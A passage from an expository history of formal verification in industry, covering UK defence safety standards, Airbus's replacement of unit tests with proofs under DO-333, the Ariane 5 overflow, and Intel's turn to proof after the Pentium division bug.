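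SHOLIS showed that a supplier could meet the standard. But Praxis had unusual skills, and the program was easier to prove because it was a single process on a single processor. King and colleagues report that the customer did not review any of the proofs. By contrast, RATP's laboratory ran thousands of its own tests on line 14. The MoD required proof from a much wider range of suppliers than RATP did, but on its flagship project it left the checking to the contractor's own independent team.

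### Praxis's other customers and the worry at NATS

Praxis also used formal methods for customers outside defence. In 1992 it delivered an information system for the air traffic controllers who handled London's five airports. Writing a formal specification during the bid led Praxis to ask the customer more than 100 questions about what the requirements meant. The answers gave it enough confidence to accept a contract larger than its annual turnover and to promise to repair major faults free for five years. Amey puts the defect rate at about 0.75 per thousand lines of code, close to a tenth of the rate for comparable systems, with productivity at least as good. According to Jones and Thomas, the system failed so rarely that the air traffic provider, NATS, later asked Praxis to retrain its staff in how to restart it.

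SPARK could save money without proof. Lockheed used it for most of the software in the C-130J transport aircraft's mission computer. Chapman reports that Lockheed saved 80% of its expected budget for an especially laborious kind of test coverage. Lockheed used only SPARK's automatic analysis of how data flows through a program, though its formal requirements and mature development process also contributed to the saving. Proof came later, in Britain, where the Royal Air Force had asked for extra analysis.

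NATS later considered SPARK and Z for a new air traffic control system, iFACTS. At a meeting Thomas attended, someone objected that if NATS gave its regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, formal proofs as evidence of safety, the regulator might always require evidence that strong. NATS went ahead anyway, and the supplier delivered the system using both SPARK and Z.

This is one participant's recollection, and the objection did not prevail, but the reasoning is sound from a buyer's point of view. Suppose proof saves £2 million on one system but leads the regulator to expect it on five later systems, where it adds £1 million to the cost of each. The buyer ends up £3 million worse off. A regulator that does not require proof may therefore still discourage it, if buyers expect any extra evidence they provide to become the minimum for later systems. The regulator could reduce this worry by stating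 in advance that it will judge each system separately.

### Defence Standard 00-56 and the safety case

The MoD replaced the interim 00-55 with a full version in August 1997. The full version kept the requirement for formal methods and included examples from SHOLIS. Its title referred to "safety related" instead of "safety critical" software.

The MoD changed its approach in December 2004, when it issued a rewritten, interim version of 00-56, a companion to 00-55 that had originally covered hazard analysis. It declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005, according to Jolliffe's *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014). McDermid, in *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards*, attributes the proposed changes to industry's experience with the old standards and to a general MoD review of its standards.

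The new 00-56 was goal-based and required a safety case, in which proof was one option among several. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes guidance that the MoD commissioned on producing a safety case for software. Such a case has to cover four things. The table applies them to an invented landing adviser that is simpler than SHOLIS. The hazard is that a helicopter lands in too strong a wind because the adviser failed to warn the crew.

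| Part of the argument | What it must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The safety requirements are the right ones | Warning whenever the wind exceeds the limit, or the reading is more than two seconds old, covers the ways in which the software could contribute to the hazard |
| Satisfaction | The software meets them | A proof that the code gives the warning, and trials with a real wind sensor |
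| Traceability | Each requirement links back to a hazard and forward to the code | A record connecting the hazard, the requirement, the design and the procedure that gives the warning |
| Quality | The software and the way it was developed are sound enough for the evidence to be trusted | No overflows, and a check that the ship has the version that engineers tested |

The supplier must also state its assumptions, such as the accuracy of the sensor. Missing information creates an "assurance deficit", for example if nobody has tried the sensor in freezing rain. The supplier can run that trial or argue that its cost would be out of proportion to the benefit, for instance because the ship's rules forbid landings in such weather.

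The main criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. A team that must argue that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is, and may not look for hazards that would disprove the argument. A safety case can also become a document that a contractor writes only to satisfy the contract and that few people read closely. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case. The fire was not a software failure, but the same assumption would be just as damaging to a safety case for software.

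Defenders reply that a good safety case makes its reasoning explicit so that an outsider can attack it. The guidance that Menon and colleagues describe requires suppliers to show that they have searched for counter-evidence and to assess how it affects the argument. It also gives an independent safety adviser a role in judging the result. Prescriptive standards have the same weakness, since a supplier can produce a required proof without asking whether the specification is right.

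This is a good but incomplete reply. The supplier still searches for the counter-evidence, and on many projects it will be paid only if the case succeeds. Much therefore depends on whether the customer has people with the time and knowledge to challenge the case. Judging by SHOLIS, the MoD had not always used such people, even when the evidence was a proof.

Suppliers and officials also struggled to tell what evidence would be enough. Menon and colleagues cite the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, where the MoD's project team had difficulty determining whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. Jolliffe writes that several attempts to provide suitable guidance under 00-56 had been inadequate, while the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The MoD decided to bring 00-55 back, and GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, lists new issues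 from December 2014 and April 2016.

The revived standard pointed suppliers towards civil standards, including IEC 61508, which recommends formal methods for software at its highest integrity level but does not require them. Jones and Thomas, who both favour formal methods, say that major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make them mandatory in IEC 61508.

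## Airbus and the avionics standards, where proof may replace tests

In civil aviation, unlike in British defence, the manufacturer proposed using proofs. Airbus wanted to replace some of its software tests with proofs, and it had to persuade the authorities to accept them. No authority had required Airbus to prove its software correct.

### How authorities approve airborne software

Aviation authorities certify software only as part of an aircraft or engine. Developers usually satisfy the authorities by following DO-178, a standard written jointly by American and European committees and known in Europe as ED-12. Version B appeared in 1992 and version C in 2011. *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), a presentation by the American avionics supplier Rockwell Collins, describes version B as an accepted way to comply with the regulations, but not the only one. A developer who prefers another way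 has to convince the authority that it is good enough.

DO-178B sets objectives but does not prescribe a development process. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) counts 66 objectives at Level A, the strictest level. Lower levels have fewer. Developers turn system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements for each function, then into source code and finally into an executable program. They must verify the result of each step against that of the previous one.

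They can do this by review, analysis or test. In a review, someone reads the document or code and judges it. An analysis is a repeatable procedure, such as calculating how long a task could take. A test runs the program. DO-178B accepts reviews and analyses for requirements and source code, but it envisages only tests for the executable program.

Developers derive the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At Level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code acts when the aircraft is on the ground and its speed is above 70 knots, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may be unnecessary.

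Moy, Ledinot and colleagues from Airbus and elsewhere report in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013) that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development. They also report that, since DO-178B came out, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. That record excludes deaths caused by the requirements themselves. The standard takes the system's safety requirements as given, and software can correctly implement a dangerous requirement, as later happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Still, anyone who proposed proof in 1999 was competing with a method that worked, so the obvious selling point was lower cost.

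### From French laboratories to the A380

Airbus's first tool for program proof was Caveat, developed by the CEA, the French atomic energy commission. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999) describes trials on real avionics code. Airbus wanted a tool that ordinary developers could use and that would replace the most tedious tests.

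In one trial, Caveat proved that a piece of logic with 32 inputs always had at least one of its ten outputs on. If each input is either on or off, the proof covered about 4.3 billion combinations. In another trial, Caveat proved 20 properties of a function that checks files before loading them into an onboard computer, including that it rejects any file whose name is longer than 49 characters. For this kind of code, proof took around 20% less time than testing. A week's training was enough for an ordinary software engineer.

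Airbus began transferring tools to its development teams in 2001 and has used Caveat since 2002, according to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009). It also adopted two tools from the German company AbsInt that calculate upper limits on a program's running time and stack memory use. Airbus had to qualify all three tools by showing that they gave the expected results on a representative set of cases.

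*Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) reports that proof replaced unit testing (testing each function separately) on one critical application of the A380. DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative, and Joyce writes that persuading the authorities was apparently "not a trivial matter". Airbus later used the same technique on the A400M military transport and the A350.

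### Caveat and weakest preconditions

A unit proof starts from a contract for a single function. The contract consists of a precondition and a postcondition, like the before-and-after conditions in the SACEM proofs. Caveat works backwards through the code from the postcondition. For each instruction, it computes the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that must hold beforehand for the desired condition to hold afterwards.

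For an assignment, this takes only a substitution. Suppose c must be at least −30 after the instruction c = s + t. Replacing c with s + t gives the weakest precondition:

s + t ≥ −30.

Requiring both s and t to be positive would also work, but it would rule out harmless cases such as s = −20 and t = 5.

A hypothetical flight-control function adds the pilot's command, s, to a trim correction, t, and limits the total, with all values in degrees.

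c = s + t
if c > 30 then c = 30

The postcondition is that c lies between −30 and 30. The tool starts with the last line. If c is above 30, the line sets it to 30, which is allowed. Otherwise the line leaves c unchanged, so c must already be at least −30. The condition needed before the last line is therefore c ≥ −30. Since the assignment sets c to s + t, this becomes s + t ≥ −30, as before.

Now suppose the contract allows s to range from −25 to 25 and t from −10 to 10. The proof fails because their sum can be as low as −35 and the programmer has forgotten to enforce the lower limit of −30. Caveat displays the condition it could not prove, which an engineer can use to find a failing case, such as s = −25 and t = −10. If the programmer adds a line that raises c to −30 whenever it is lower, the proof succeeds, and the function is correct for every input the contract allows.

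Loops are harder because the tool cannot step backwards through an unknown number of repetitions. An engineer must often supply a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. Randimbivololona and colleagues thought the method suited avionics code because its loops tend to be very simple, such as a search through an array.

### Astrée and abstract interpretation

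Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot, who had introduced abstract interpretation in 1977, developed Astrée with colleagues at the École normale supérieure in Paris. Astrée checks programs for run-time errors such as overflows, and engineers do not have to write a contract for each function.

The simplest form of the method tracks a separate interval for each variable, as in the averaging example. Here, v is an airspeed between 0 and 400 knots, and each variable can hold whole numbers up to 32,767.

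a = 50 × v
b = 20,000 − a
total = a + b

The analyser calculates that a and b each lie between 0 and 20,000, so neither can overflow, whatever the airspeed. For the total, it adds the two intervals and gets 0 to 40,000. The upper limit is too large, so it warns of an overflow. This is a false alarm, because the total is always exactly 20,000. The analyser has combined the largest a with the largest b, which never occur together. One remedy is to track limits on the sum of each pair of variables as well. The analyser then calculates that a + b is 20,000 and does not raise the alarm.

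Flight-control software repeats the same cycle for hours, so the analyser must also find intervals that hold after any number of cycles. Suppose a counter, n, starts at 0, and each cycle adds 1 if n is below 1,000 and otherwise resets it to 0. The analyser finds the interval 0 to 0, then 0 to 1, then 0 to 2. Rather than continue one step at a time, it then assumes that n has no upper limit and analyses the cycle again. Because the program adds 1 only when n is below 1,000, the result is 0 to 1,000. Analysing another cycle gives the same interval, which proves that n never leaves it.

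AbsInt, which now sells Astrée, reports that in 2003 the tool proved the absence of run-time errors in the primary flight-control software of an Airbus model. It analysed 132,000 lines of C in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Its designers had specialised it for control programs generated from engineers' diagrams, and it gives almost no false alarms on these programs. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, still insist that users reduce the few remaining alarms to zero, since nobody can assume that an unexplained alarm is false.

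AbsInt also lists the A380 among the aircraft for which Airbus used Astrée. But two years after the A380 entered service, Souyris and colleagues still described this use of Astrée as being validated for future projects. It therefore seems that Astrée was an extra check on the A380, while Caveat's proofs replaced tests.

### Ariane 5

An integer overflow had already destroyed a French-led launcher, the first Ariane 5, which veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Software in its inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's motion, had tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number was too large to fit. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way, and the main computer then read diagnostic data as if it were flight data.

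Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4. The inquiry board found that the engineers had identified seven conversions that might overflow but protected only four, partly to limit the load on the computer. They believed that physical limits or a large safety margin made the other three safe. This was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster. The calculation that failed wasn't needed after lift-off.

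An interval analysis would have warned about the conversion if someone had given it Ariane 5's range of speeds, but not if they had given it Ariane 4's. The failure is therefore an equally good argument for using tools that search for overflows and for checking the assumptions engineers give them.

The accident did directly affect static analysis, which examines programs without running them. Alain Deutsch, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, had built an analyser based on abstract interpretation, and engineers applied it to Ariane 5's software after the failure. In 1999 he co-founded PolySpace Technologies to sell tools of this kind.

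It is harder to show that Ariane influenced Airbus. Randimbivololona and colleagues, writing three years after the accident, justified their work by the growing size of avionics software and the falling cost-effectiveness of tests. Airbus (2004) told a software engineering conference in Linz that testing alone would not meet its future needs. The accident may have made French managers and funders more receptive to the theory, but the theory was almost 20 years old by then, and the growing burden of testing gave Airbus its own reason to want it.

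### DO-333 and the conditions for replacing a test

The committee revising DO-178B first met in March 2005 and set up a subgroup on formal methods. The subgroup's two chairs came from NASA and a British maker of engine controls. Its members included engineers from Airbus, Dassault and Rockwell Collins, officials from the American and European aviation authorities, and Peter Amey of Praxis. Their work led to DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in December 2011. It lets developers use formal analysis in place of some tests, and applies only to those who want to claim certification credit for that analysis.

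A developer first has to justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never shows a property as true when it might be false. The formal model must also be conservative, so that anything proved about the model is true of the real system. Joyce describes a system with three inputs, in which x turns the power on, z turns it off, and y can also turn it on. If the model leaves out y, a developer can prove that the power stays off after z until x arrives, which is false of the real system. A model that lets the power come on at any moment is conservative, but the developer can prove less about it.

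Proofs about source code raise a further problem, because aircraft run executable code. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who helped draft the supplement, explain in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that developers must show that the compiler has preserved whatever they proved.

Developers also need something to replace the measurement of test coverage, since a proof does not execute any code. DO-333 has four substitutes, which can be applied to the function that limits c:

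- The proof must cover each requirement completely, and its assumptions must be justified. Someone has to check that s really does stay between −25 and 25.
- The requirements must be complete. The postcondition above fails here, because a function that always returned zero would satisfy it. The contract should say that c equals s + t within the limits and the nearest limit otherwise.
- Data must flow only as intended. Here, c should depend on s and t and on nothing else.
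- A reviewer must look for code that can never run or that corresponds to no requirement, a rule that fits awkwardly with neural networks.

A developer who proves everything possible must still test the software on the real computer, to check its timing and its interaction with the hardware. Souyris and colleagues add that Airbus often develops new hardware for each aircraft, and that large test campaigns expose faults in the hardware too.

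Joyce had the more practical worry that a company might prove most of a component and still do almost as much testing as before. The subgroup concluded that developers could establish coverage of a component by proof or by tests, but not yet by a mixture, so the usual coverage rules apply when a developer proves most of a component and tests the rest. Airbus deals with this by choosing separately for each function whether to prove it or test it in full.

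### What Airbus and Dassault gained

Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took Airbus less effort overall than unit testing, even after counting the extra analysis of compiled code. Much of the saving came during maintenance, when engineers could rerun the proofs automatically. Moy and Ledinot give no figure for the saving.

Dassault Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets, does give one. From 2004 it experimented with proving that its flight-control software would cope with abnormal inputs. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the necessary conditions, and deductive methods like Caveat's proved the rest. Setting up the analysis took about a person-month, roughly what engineers had needed to check the same conditions by hand, so the first release saved nothing. Each later release saved about a person-month, so Dassault would save about four person-months over five releases. The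 proofs replaced human analysis rather than tests, because Dassault had never tested these conditions.

Airbus found its early savings from formal tools disappointing. *Formalise to automate* (2018), by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, reports that verification had grown to about 70% of the development cost of Airbus's avionics software, and that a decade of formal tools had improved efficiency only to a limited extent. Designers still wrote low-level requirements in informal pseudo-code, so engineers had to prepare the input for each tool by hand. Airbus then had designers write the requirements in a formal language from the start, and its software can turn each requirement into either a contract to prove or a test. Airbus also replaced Caveat with Frama-C, a newer toolset from the CEA.

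Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. It had not achieved this by 2018, when the team was "very confident" of a 50% cut on its first two projects but had no firm measurements. Even a 50% cut would not halve the cost of a whole project, which also includes integration testing and other work.

The figures on adoption are more solid. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 60 developers, each with 12 days' training, were using the process on three new products. They had written 3,315 C functions and proved 98.5% of them, leaving about 50 to test. Engineers had to write loop invariants for 10% of the functions and finish proofs interactively for only 2.3%. Airbus had made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it developed in-house.

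The process also includes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code specifies. It largely closes the gap between source code and executable code that DO-333 requires developers to address. In early 2026, AbsInt announced in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi Function Computer New Generation* that CompCert had been qualified for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional airliners. CompCert was the first compiler to earn certification credit under DO-178C and DO-333. The qualification came 14 years after DO-333 was published and about eight years after Airbus engineers named the ATR computer as one of their next projects.

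### American practice

American engineers had helped to write DO-333, but their companies were slower to use it to replace tests. According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, the agency commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 to show how it might work. The resulting report, *Formal methods case studies for DO-333* (Cofer and Miller, 2014), applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system and shows what evidence each could provide. The report illustrates the methods but does not carry out a complete certification. By then, Airbus had been using unit proof for more than a decade.

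Rockwell Collins had built a microprocessor with formally proved separation between programs, and a translator that let engineers run model checkers on their usual design diagrams. It used such tools on the software that manages windows on the Boeing 787's cockpit displays. But the company, now Collins Aerospace, has tended to use formal tools to find design errors early and to automate the existing process. *FM@Collins* (Cofer, 2019) describes a tool that reviews the design of crew-alerting systems and generates tests for them. The tool was first used for certification in September 2018 and saved $1.5 million on one programme. It made tests cheaper to produce, whereas Airbus used unit proofs to replace tests.

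In his slides, Cofer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether formal methods would satisfy certification objectives, and gives cost as the real reason to use them. Collins Aerospace's *Injecting Formal Methods into the Mainstream* (2019) lists five arguments for persuading a project to adopt them: they are better, they are cheaper, competitors use them, competitors can't use them, and the customer insists on them.

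*Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013), a survey funded by the US Air Force, gives a wider, though rough, picture. It draws on interviews with 31 people at nine American aerospace organisations. Eighteen said their organisation's use of formal methods had increased in the previous five years, and two said it had fallen. A poster of the results, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, sorts the 120 barriers the interviewees named into categories.

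| Barrier | Responses |
|---|---|
| Education | 27 |
| Tools | 20 |
| Industrial environment | 16 |
| Engineering | 11 |
| Certification | 11 |
| Misconceptions | 11 |
| Scalability | 10 |
| Evidence of benefits | 8 |
| Cost | 6 |

Some of the certification concerns were specific to American aerospace. Respondents thought that authorities were unfamiliar with formal methods and reluctant to change, and some wondered whether a certification based on formal analysis would stand up in court. But only 11 of the 120 responses concerned certification. Four cited lack of credit, which DO-333 had just begun to address.

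Davis chose survey participants with known interest or experience in formal methods. Of the 31, 11 worked for Rockwell Collins, Davis's own employer, and only two worked for Boeing and one for the Federal Aviation Administration. The survey is therefore good evidence of what frustrated American enthusiasts, but much weaker evidence of why others didn't use formal methods.

### Why the firms differed

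DO-178B and ED-12B were equivalent, so the wording of the standard cannot explain the difference. Regulators on neither side of the Atlantic directly required proof. Regulation still mattered, because it made Airbus pay for a great deal of unit testing, which proof could then replace. A company free to skip those tests would have had much less to gain from proof. Airbus adopted unit proof voluntarily, after a trial that saved about 20%, which complicates the view of B's developers at CLEARSY that industry adopts formal methods only when forced to or for a tenfold gain in speed.

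The companies' positions in the supply chain probably matter more. Airbus builds the aircraft and writes some of its most critical software itself, so it could choose one process, negotiate it with the authorities and reuse it on the A380, A400M and A350. Rockwell Collins supplies many different customers and has to fit its methods to their programmes. Generating conventional tests automatically is the safer investment for such a supplier, because every customer and authority already accepts those tests.

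Airbus also had laboratories nearby that would build what it needed. Correnson, a developer at the CEA, jokes in a presentation that in 2011 Airbus was "furious" at having to finish difficult proofs interactively in Coq, a proof assistant. By 2012, the laboratory had added a component that let its tool prove far more automatically. Airbus's engineers also partly credit the success of their new process to the teaching of formal methods in engineering schools, while education was the barrier Americans named most often.

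Culture could explain this, but universities and research funding could explain it equally well. French nationality alone does not explain the practice, because Dassault, which was also French and had the same tools, still described its use of them as experimental in 2013. TrustInSoft (2025), which sells a formal code analyser, reports that Thales has more recently chosen the tool for its future avionics, but mainly to strengthen cybersecurity and reliability.

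The published record may also exaggerate the contrast. Airbus's engineers have described their methods in detail for more than 20 years, often with academic co-authors. In *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins writes that companies routinely use proprietary formal tools without publishing much about them, and that some of the technology goes by other names, such as "model-based" development. Collins Aerospace's presentation lists "code words" for formal methods, including "qualified tools" and "automated test case generation".

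## Intel and chip design, where proof followed the Pentium division bug

Airbus used proofs to replace tests that its regulators would otherwise have expected. Intel didn't need a regulator's approval to sell a processor, so it decided for itself how much checking was enough. In 1994 a rare error in the Pentium's division circuit cost Intel $475 million. Since then, the company has taken care to prove its processors' arithmetic correct.

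### How the Pentium divided

Intel's earlier 486 processor divided much as people do on paper, one binary digit of the answer at a time. The Pentium, released in 1993, used SRT division to find two at a time. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, explains how the method worked and where it failed.

The slow part of long division is choosing each digit exactly. SRT division allows negative digits, so a later digit can correct an earlier one that was slightly too large. To divide 87 by 3, someone might guess 3 for the tens digit. Since 30 × 3 is 90, which is 3 too many, the next digit is −1 and the answer is 30 − 1 = 29. Because each guess only has to be close, a processor can look it up in a table using just the leading digits of the divisor and the remainder.

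The Pentium worked in base 4 and chose each digit from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Its table had 2,048 entries, selected by 4 bits of the divisor and 7 bits of the remainder. Let r be the current remainder divided by the divisor, and q the digit from the table. The processor subtracts q and multiplies by 4 to get the next value:

r′ = 4(r − q).

The method works as long as r stays between −8/3 and 8/3. Suppose r is 2.6. The correct digit is 2, which gives 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, still within range. If the table returns 0 instead, the next value is 10.4. Even the largest digit, 2, then gives 4 × 8.4 = 33.6, and no later digit can correct the error. Five entries in the Pentium's table held 0 when they should have held 2.

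The processor could reach the five bad entries, out of 2,048, only after a rare sequence of intermediate results, which happened in about one in 9 billion random divisions. A tester who tried a billion random divisions would have had roughly one chance in ten of seeing an error, and would have needed about 27 billion for a 95% chance. The errors were also small, usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit. Harrison (2003), in *Intel's Successes with Formal Methods*, notes that the divider had run billions of test cases and real applications successfully.

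### Five missing entries or sixteen

In its white paper, Intel blamed a script that omitted a few entries when loading the table into the chip's circuitry. Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope, reconstructed the table from its transistors and found that 16 entries were missing, 11 of which had no effect.

The pattern points to a mathematical mistake. To save time, the Pentium looked up each digit using an estimate of the remainder that could be one row of the table too low. To allow for this, the designers had to lower some of the boundaries between regions of the table. They mistakenly lowered the upper boundary of the region of 2s as well, and the entries this cut off were filled with zeros. Shirriff suspects Intel's statement was "technically true but misleading", because the "script" may have been the program that calculated the table.

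Robert Colwell, who led the design of the next processor, the Pentium Pro, gave a third account. He said that engineers shrank the table late in the project and had a proof that this was safe, but the proof was wrong and the testers trusted it. This account is probably untrue. Colwell thought that the Pentium had inherited its table from the 486, but the 486 had no such table. The Pentium's circuit also had eight unused rows, which engineers short of space could have removed instead. Shirriff's explanation fits the physical evidence best, although Intel's engineers knew things about the project that can't be seen under a microscope.

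Intel fixed the bug by putting 2 in the missing entries and in all the unused ones. This removed the jagged boundary from the table and made the circuit about a third simpler.

### A $475 million loss

Intel's own testers found the error in May 1994. The company considered it trivial and quietly corrected later chips. In October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed that a Pentium gave the wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441. Intel's support line dismissed his report, so he emailed magazines and other people who might be interested.

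Intel then offered replacements only to customers who could convince one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. This angered customers. CNN covered the bug on 22 November, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. A week later, Intel agreed to replace the chip for anyone who asked.

Intel had calculated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, which implies that the user does about 900 divisions a day. IBM thought the error could happen every few days, but it had a competing processor, and Shirriff thinks IBM contrived its analysis to hit the bad cases. Nicely appears to have been the only person who noticed the error in ordinary use. The replacement programme therefore probably cost far more than the wrong answers did.

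Pentium engineer Ken Shoemaker suggested that the outcry was so strong because customers could easily reproduce the error on their own computers. Intel's marketing also contributed. The company had previously dealt with faults by talking engineer to engineer with computer makers, but an Intel veteran told TechRadar in *Pentium FDIV* (2014) that the "Intel Inside" campaign, begun in 1991, led users to contact Intel directly when something went wrong.

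### Formal work before the bug

Chip makers had been using formal methods for years by then. In 1982, IBM engineers described proving that the detailed logic of the 3081 mainframe matched its flowcharts. The British VIPER project followed later that decade. In 1992, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a model checker to find errors in the Futurebus+ standard, which specified how processors should keep their copies of shared data consistent.

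The title of Fix's *Fifteen Years of Formal Property Verification in Intel* (2008) indicates that Intel also began this work in about 1993, before Nicely found the bug.

The bug did change Intel's priorities. McLellan (2019), in *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, summarises management's reaction as "don't ever let this happen again" and reports that in 1996 Intel began proving properties of the Pentium's floating-point unit, which does arithmetic on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. In their slides, Intel engineers Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) also date the company's focus on proving arithmetic to the bug. Without the bug, Intel would probably still have used model checking, but it might have taken much longer to prove that its processors divided correctly.

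### Equivalence checking

Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit give the same outputs for every input. Designers describe a chip in a language that is similar to a programming language, and software turns that description into logic gates. Engineers and tools then rearrange the gates to make the circuit faster or smaller, and any change could introduce an error.

An adder makes a good example. In each column, it adds two input bits, a and b, to the carry from the previous column, c. It must then decide whether to carry 1 into the next column. Two designs for this part are:

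Design 1: (a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)

Design 2: (a and b) or (c and (a xor b))

Here "a xor b" means that exactly one of a and b is 1. If a and b are both 1, both designs carry 1, and if a and b are both 0, both designs carry 0. If a and b differ, "a and b" is 0 and both designs pass on c. The designs therefore agree in all eight cases.

A 64-bit adder has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, but nobody has to try them all. Suppose the two adders calculate each digit of the sum in the same way and start with the same carry. By the argument above, they pass the same carry to the second column, then to the third, and so on to the end. They must therefore give the same total for every pair of inputs.

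Real designs rarely match this neatly, so a tool searches for internal points where the two circuits always agree and uses them to split the problem into smaller parts. It then uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for inputs that make a logical formula true, to check whether any pair of corresponding outputs can differ. If a designer left "a and b" out of Design 2, the solver could return a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, for which the correct carry is 1 but the faulty circuit would give 0.

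*Chips with Confidence*, a presentation on Intel's formal tools, describes equivalence checking as widely deployed across the industry. Equivalence checking would have caught the Pentium bug if a script had dropped entries from a correct table. But if Shirriff is right, the table was wrong before anyone built the circuit, so the circuit would have matched it. To catch that mistake, engineers would have had to prove that division using the table gave correct results.

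### Symbolic simulation

An ordinary simulator runs a model of a circuit on particular 0s and 1s. A symbolic simulator can also use variables, so one run covers many cases. If a is 1, b is x and c is y, either design of the carry circuit gives "x or y", which covers all four combinations of x and y. With variables for all three inputs, the simulator produces a formula for each output, and a tool can check that the circuit always adds correctly.

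Intel mainly used a version called symbolic trajectory evaluation, which adds the value "unknown" to the usual 0 and 1. An "and" gate with a 0 on one input gives 0 even if the other input is unknown. Engineers can therefore mark most of a chip as unknown and study only the part that matters for one instruction. If they mark too much, an unknown value reaches the output and they must supply more detail, but they will not get a false proof.

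The formulas can become enormous, particularly for multiplication. Engineers then split the problem into smaller cases and use a theorem prover to show that the cases cover everything. *Practical Formal Verification in Microprocessor Design* (Jones, O'Leary and Seger, 2001) describes how Intel combined the two techniques to verify a floating-point adder against IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. The standard gave Intel a precise specification that customers already accepted, which most software developers lack.

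### Model checking

Adding two numbers is a single calculation, but much of a processor's work happens over a series of steps, in which its parts store data, wait for one another and take turns using shared circuits. Model checking suits this work because it examines sequences of states.

Suppose units A and B share a connection to memory. The controller gives the connection to A whenever A requests it, and to B only when B requests it and A does not. If neither unit has the connection at the start, a model checker finds three reachable states: neither has it, only A has it, or only B has it. A and B can therefore never have the connection at the same time.

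An engineer might also require that every unit that keeps requesting a turn eventually gets one. This property fails, and the model checker returns a loop in which A requests a turn in every cycle and B waits forever. Testers could easily miss this if A always stops requesting at some point in their tests.

A real chip has too many states to list. One solution is to describe large sets of states with a single formula, such as "A has the connection". Another is bounded model checking, which uses a SAT solver to check whether a violation can occur within a fixed number of cycles, such as the first 50. This finds bugs quickly, but a clean result does not cover later cycles unless engineers add an inductive argument like the one in RATP's PERF. *Chips with Confidence* reports that Intel mainly uses the bounded method to check individual blocks and the interfaces between them.

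### From Pentium 4 to Core i7

According to Harrison, who worked at Intel, the number of bugs rose fourfold with each generation as the company's designs grew, and engineers introduced about 8,000 while designing the Pentium 4. Testing and other checks caught almost all of them before manufacture. Intel used symbolic simulation and theorem proving on the floating-point unit, and model checking on the rules for exchanging data between parts of the system. Harrison writes that formal verification covered about 20% of the design and found many "high-quality bugs".

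For another processor, the Itanium, Harrison and colleagues used a theorem prover to verify algorithms for division, square roots and functions such as logarithms. Some algorithms for calculating 1/x were too intricate for one general argument, because a few values of x have reciprocals that are unusually hard to round correctly. They proved these algorithms correct for all other values, then used number theory to list the difficult ones and checked each of them. Some proofs took about 100 million basic logical steps. They found several bugs and ways to make some algorithms more efficient.

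AMD, Intel's main competitor, also turned to proof after seeing how much the Pentium bug cost Intel. In 1995 J Strother Moore, Matt Kaufmann and AMD's Tom Lynch used the theorem prover ACL2 to prove that the division program in AMD's K5 processor rounded its results correctly. David Russinoff later did the same for the multiplication, division and square root algorithms of AMD's later K7 processor.

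At first, Intel used proofs alongside its usual tests. It relied on proofs more for the Core i7, released in 2008. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that formal verification became the main way of checking the execution cluster, which carries out the processor's basic operations. For this cluster, Intel stopped using coverage-driven tests, which measure how much of the design they exercise. The formal work took about 20 person-years.

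If an engineer cost $200,000 a year, the work would have cost $4 million. Ignoring inflation and any savings on tests, it would pay for itself if it cut the chance of another $475 million loss by just under one percentage point. The proofs covered only the part of the processor that contained the arithmetic behind the 1994 bug, and the company still tested the finished processor.

### Why chips suited proof

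A circuit has a fixed number of memory elements, whereas a program may create new data as it runs. Harrison adds that hardware designs are usually more modular than software, which makes it easier to prove one part at a time, and that more of the proof work can be automated.

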